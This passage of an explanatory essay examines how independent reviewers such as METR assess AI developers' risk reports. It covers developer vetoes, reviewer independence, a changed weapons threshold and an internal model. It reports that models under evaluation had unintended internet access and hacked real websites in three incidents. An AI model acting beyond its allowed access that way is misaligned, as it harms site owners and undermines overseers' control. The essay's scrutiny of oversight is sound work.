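| What the developer could do before publication | Remove sensitive information and, in 2026, veto the whole review | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Comment on a draft |

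The veto is the most worrying of these terms. METR agreed to it in both 2026 reviews because the process was still a pilot, and says it wants future checks to cover only sensitive information. Anthropic did not use the veto. It requested no redactions from the May review, and in March METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared.

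Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. METR said of its 2025 review that Anthropic's check before publication had not changed its conclusions or tone. That is reassuring, but METR may have underestimated the effect, as the agents in the price experiments underestimated how much their position had influenced them. The assessment of four companies avoided most of this problem because, according to METR (2026), each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

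METR accepts no compensation for this work, so pay is less of a concern than it was with the auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories paid. But companies give METR free access to their models, and it could not do these reviews without their cooperation. A developer that disliked a harsh review could invite someone else next time. Letting a regulator or another outside body choose the reviewer would prevent this, as random assignment did in Gujarat.

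### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Builders do sometimes revise a judgement against their own interest, though these incidents would have been hard to ignore.

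No outsider had reviewed this report on the same terms as the earlier ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company on behalf of its public mission, can now demand an external review. It had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report did include a review by Claude. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude raised one of his own concerns, that a company that knows what it will measure may end up improving the measurement instead of the model. Claude's comments may be useful, but Anthropic trained Claude as well as the models under review.

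An outside reviewer could also have examined a change in Anthropic's criteria. The Next Web reports that the company's threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that help might have been enough. The new wording may describe the danger better, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable main scenario, but he wants a much higher bar for changing rules while a decision depends on them. Someone outside the company could judge the new wording before learning which models would fall below the threshold.

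The report also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic says is somewhat more capable than its best released model and plans to use only internally. METR's agreement with Anthropic in the spring depended partly on weeks or months of public use. An internal model has no such record, so reviewers would have to rely on their own tests and on what the company has noticed.

Companies do not always notice safety incidents involving their own models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during some evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of past evaluations, which it began after events at OpenAI. Before that review, its staff could have sincerely told an outsider that they knew of no such incidents. An outside reviewer therefore needs to see how the company searches for incidents, and preferably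 to search a sample of the records herself.

Reviews also have to keep up with new models. METR published its review of the automated-research case in May, about three months after the risk report. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model to which the review did not apply. Dividing the work can save time. According to a report on Webull, Anthropic's updated policy lets several outside reviewers each examine part of an unredacted report.

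Dividing a report among several reviewers would let a biologist judge the evidence on weapons and a software engineer judge the evidence on sabotage. But the same survey of 16 staff supported both the sabotage report and the case on automated research. METR learned in its first review that five people had changed or withdrawn their answers, and in its second that one of them had never answered the question directly. If Anthropic divides a report this way, at least one reviewer should read all of it and check any evidence that supports more than one part.
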